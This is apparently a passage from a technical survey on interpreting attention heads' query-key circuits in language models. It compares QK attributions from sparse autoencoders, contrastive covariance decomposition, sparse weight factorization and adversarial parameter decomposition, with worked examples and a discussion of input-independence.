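Putting the reconstructed patterns back into GPT-2 restored almost all the performance it loses without its normal patterns. This is a fairly easy test, because removing the patterns did limited harm. On the IOI task, the strongest feature pair for both the name mover L10H0 and the copy suppressor L10H7 involved attention to names. The method also found a query feature that was active on a large share of tokens and interacted with a key feature for the start-of-text marker, so heads may have a learned signal for attending to nothing in particular. Many other features remained hard to interpret.

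### Attributing a score to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, started from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. If the query position contains features f with activations a_f and directions d_f, and the key position contains features g, then the main part of the attention score is

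Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (d_f^T W_QK d_g)

The rest of the score comes from biases and from what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions. The quantity in brackets depends only on the weights and the learned directions, while the activations come from a particular prompt. So the method requires text to train the autoencoders and a prompt whose attention scores are to be explained.

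They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, the narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally, and the text ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The relevant heads seemed to combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts or uncles. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of selected heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

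They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspected that other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many. Intervening on any single head would probably have made that head look as if it hardly mattered.

In another example, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fit, and others when it did not. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

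Kamath and colleagues noticed that the eigenvalues of W_QK tended to be positive in heads that respond to a match and negative in heads that respond to a mismatch. This resembles the 2021 matching score, but leaves out the vocabulary. O'Desky's theorem about symmetric parts doesn't rule out this pattern, but Kamath and colleagues give no baseline for how often other heads show a similar skew.

The method explains attention scores but not how they compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but must inspect them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

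Anthropic researchers later applied the method to an induction head for poetry and described the results on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and the strongest interactions include a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line. An ordinary induction head would match the token itself. A matching score computed from the full QK circuit measures matches between identical tokens, so it could easily miss a head that matches sounds.

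*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also includes the OV side. It uses features from before and after an attention layer to express the head's computation as weighted rules, which are skip-trigrams with features in place of tokens. In each rule, one feature followed later by another makes an output feature more or less likely.

### Contrasting matched and unmatched keys

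Sparse autoencoders find features without being told what to look for. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead choose a property and ask which directions a head uses to match it. For each query q, they need two keys, k⁺ with the same value of the property and k⁻ with a different value. Everything else about the two keys must be the same. They then average over many examples:

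ΔC = average of q (k⁺)^T − average of q (k⁻)^T

The singular vectors of ΔC give the directions for the property in queries and in keys, and the number of large singular values gives the property's dimension.

Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates that represent independent properties, each with a value of 1 or −1. To isolate the first property, the method uses a key k⁺ with the same first coordinate as q and a key k⁻ with the opposite one. Both keys have the same random second coordinate. The average of q (k⁺)^T then has 1 in its top left entry and zeros elsewhere, and the average of q (k⁻)^T has −1 in that entry and zeros elsewhere. The only nonzero entry of their difference is a 2 in the top left, so the method correctly finds one dimension, the first coordinate.

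Lee and colleagues tested this on attention heads they trained to retrieve a label by matching two hidden properties. The method recovered the true dimensions when the head had enough room for both properties. Swapping two keys' recovered coordinates for both properties at once moved all the attention from one key to the other. The same swap in random subspaces of equal size moved much less attention.

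When the two properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the correct dimensions. This is a serious limitation because superposition is why one would want such a method.

Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They looked for directions that represent categories in heads that pick items from a list, and for directions that link related items. Unlike QK attributions, the method requires no autoencoder, but it requires carefully paired prompts and a property chosen in advance.

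### Sparse factors of the weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, need much less data. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB whose factors are mostly zeros. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Singular vectors also split a matrix into simple terms, but each term usually involves almost every coordinate.

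By default, the method makes AB reproduce the outputs of W on a small sample of activations. At equal accuracy, it used less than 1% of the data that transcoders and other trained replacements required. Another version uses no data and minimizes ‖W − AB‖². Yan and colleagues point out that this version treats all input directions as equally important, so it can waste its limited nonzero entries on directions that rarely occur in the model's activations.

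They first replaced single MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, several Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on tasks such as IOI. They then tested whether the top units were sufficient for the task by replacing all other units' activations with averages, and whether the top units were necessary by replacing their activations in the same way. Their method generally reached the same targets with fewer connections than the alternatives.

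The evidence for attention is less direct. Yan and colleagues replaced attention matrices only as part of replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, and the errors accumulated enough that they had to fine-tune the nonzero entries. They also factorized the individual weight matrices rather than the product W_QK.

The number of connections depends on the coordinates. Rotating the residual stream, or a head's queries and keys together, generally makes sparse factors dense without changing what the model does. MLP matrices are less affected because the nonlinearity gives individual neurons a meaning that rotation would destroy. A small number of connections in an attention matrix is therefore partly due to the coordinates that training happened to produce.

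### Decomposing a whole model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers mainly at the company Goodfire, learns its units from the weights and data together. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six 128-dimensional heads. It uses RoPE and RMSNorm. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes every matrix W apart from the embedding and unembedding as

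W = Σ_c u_c v_c^T + Δ

Each term u_c v_c^T is a rank-one subcomponent that reads along v_c and writes along u_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent features in superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training pushes Δ towards zero.

Many decompositions would satisfy this equation. To choose among them, the team trained a second network to predict each subcomponent's "causal importance", a score from 0 to 1 for how necessary it is at each position in a text. Training keeps as few subcomponents important as possible, while requiring that weakening the unimportant ones, in any combination, leaves the model's output nearly unchanged.

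Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together would be too weak a test. If two subcomponents have large but opposite effects, removing both changes nothing, so both would appear unnecessary even though removing either one alone would show that they matter. The team therefore weakened subcomponents by random amounts and searched for the combinations that did the most damage.

The decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are ever used. An average of 205 are important at any one position. How well they reproduce the model depends on the treatment of the others:

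| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with nonzero importance | 2.94 |

A loss of 2.94 is about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. Deliberately harmful combinations were much worse, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for one and 25 after 160 steps. Yan and colleagues also report that, when they replaced single MLP matrices, the original version of this method was not accurate enough for their comparison of circuits.

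### Interaction strength between subcomponents

Splitting W_Q and W_K also splits the QK matrix. For one head at offset τ, and leaving out Δ,

W_Q^T R_τ W_K = Σ_c Σ_c' v_c (u_c^T R_τ u_c') v_c'^T

where c runs over query subcomponents and c' over key subcomponents. The vectors v_c and v_c' read from the residual stream and are the same for every head. The vectors u_c and u_c' extend over all six heads, and each head uses its own 128 entries. One pair of subcomponents can therefore affect attention in several heads at once.

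In layer 1 (counting from zero), 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents are in use, which makes 720 pairs. The team measured each pair with the static interaction strength:

s_c s_c' |v_c| |v_c'| (u_c^T R_τ u_c')

The lengths |v_c| and |v_c'| put all subcomponents on the same scale. Only the signs s_c and s_c' come from data. The sign s_c is that of the subcomponent's average activation v_c · x on tokens where the subcomponent is causally important, and s_c' is defined in the same way.

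The formula needs these signs because the weights do not determine them. Suppose a head has dimension one, with u_c = 2, u_c' = 3 and both reading vectors of length 1, so the interaction is 6. Replacing u_c and v_c with −u_c and −v_c leaves their product, and therefore the matrix, unchanged, but the interaction becomes −6. If v_c · x is usually −1 in the first version, it is usually 1 in the second. Multiplying the interaction by the sign of this usual value gives −6 in both versions, which is the effect on the attention score when the key activation is 1.

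The team saw some evidence that certain subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one with positive activations and one with negative. An average sign would be misleading for these subcomponents, because a single static strength could describe one computation correctly and the other with its sign reversed.

### The pair behind previous-token attention

Head L1H1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but several other heads in layer 1 also attend to recent tokens. To find the cause, the team looked at the largest subcomponents of W_Q and W_K, labeled q:316 and k:329, which are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively.

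Their static interaction is strong and positive at short distances and weak or negative further back. The same pattern appears in several heads, and it fits the way RoPE can produce positional attention from nearly constant queries and keys.

The team then tested this on the running model by removing query subcomponents one at a time. Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other subcomponent had no visible effect on this attention.

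This ablation alone doesn't isolate the pair, because q:316 also interacts with other keys. One is k:119, which is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together, q:316 and k:119 direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. In another test, the team subtracted only the contribution of the pair q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores, and this too eliminated the attention to recent tokens. Both tests measured only attention, so they don't show how much the pair matters for the model's predictions.

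Even if the heads share a query and key mechanism, they seem to carry different parts of the previous token's vector. The team found that the subspaces the heads' OV matrices read from overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. Someone who read only L1H1 would correctly identify a previous-token head but miss much of what the layer copies from that token.

Other pairs are more selective. The query subcomponent q:308, which responds to forms of "to be", combines with the key subcomponent k:218, which responds to "it", to detect phrases such as "it is". This happens mainly in L1H3 and less so in L1H5. The detector is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

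Interference can affect this method too. As the Transformer Circuits Thread article points out, multiplying one subcomponent's writing vector by a later one's reading vector gives the same kind of virtual weights as before. A large static interaction does not by itself show that the model uses it, so the ablations are an essential part of the evidence for the previous-token pair.

### Are these readings still input-independent?

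Most of the methods above use data to choose their directions, so it is unclear whether their results apply to untested inputs.

Readings that use directions learned from data arguably still count as readings of the weights. For any two fixed directions d_f and d_g, d_f^T W_QK d_g is the same for every prompt, wherever the directions came from. Data helps to choose the coordinates but does not change the matrix. Vocabulary readings also depend on data, because training on text produced the token embeddings. Parameter decomposition has a further advantage over autoencoders, because its subcomponents and Δ add up exactly to the original weights, while an autoencoder leaves an error that varies with the input.

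The opposing view is that researchers rarely report just one number. They say that a head attends from verbs to "it", or that one pair of subcomponents causes previous-token attention. Such claims imply that the other terms don't matter, and which terms don't matter depends on the data. A mask trained on web text removes pairs of features that don't interact in web text. A dictionary may have no direction for a feature that was absent from its training data, and the sign in the static interaction strength is an average over text.

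Interference weights make this objection stronger. A weight between Hebrew and Java is still part of the model, even if the researchers' text never activates it. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore these weights, because the weights don't help the model and may make it worse, but Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced.

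Both answers are right, but about different claims. A claim about a single virtual weight holds for every input, subject to the usual corrections for normalization and position, but a claim about everything a head does holds only for inputs like those used to choose and filter the directions. The data-free version of sparse weight decomposition avoids this dependence when choosing its units, though Yan and colleagues still use task examples to select the important ones.

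To make the second kind of statement about all inputs, researchers would also have to bound the effect of everything they left out, as Gross and colleagues did for their maximum-finding models. The parameter decomposition comes closest to testing this, because it searches for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. It fails after 160 search steps, so those subcomponents can still change the output drastically, although such combinations may never occur when the model runs normally.
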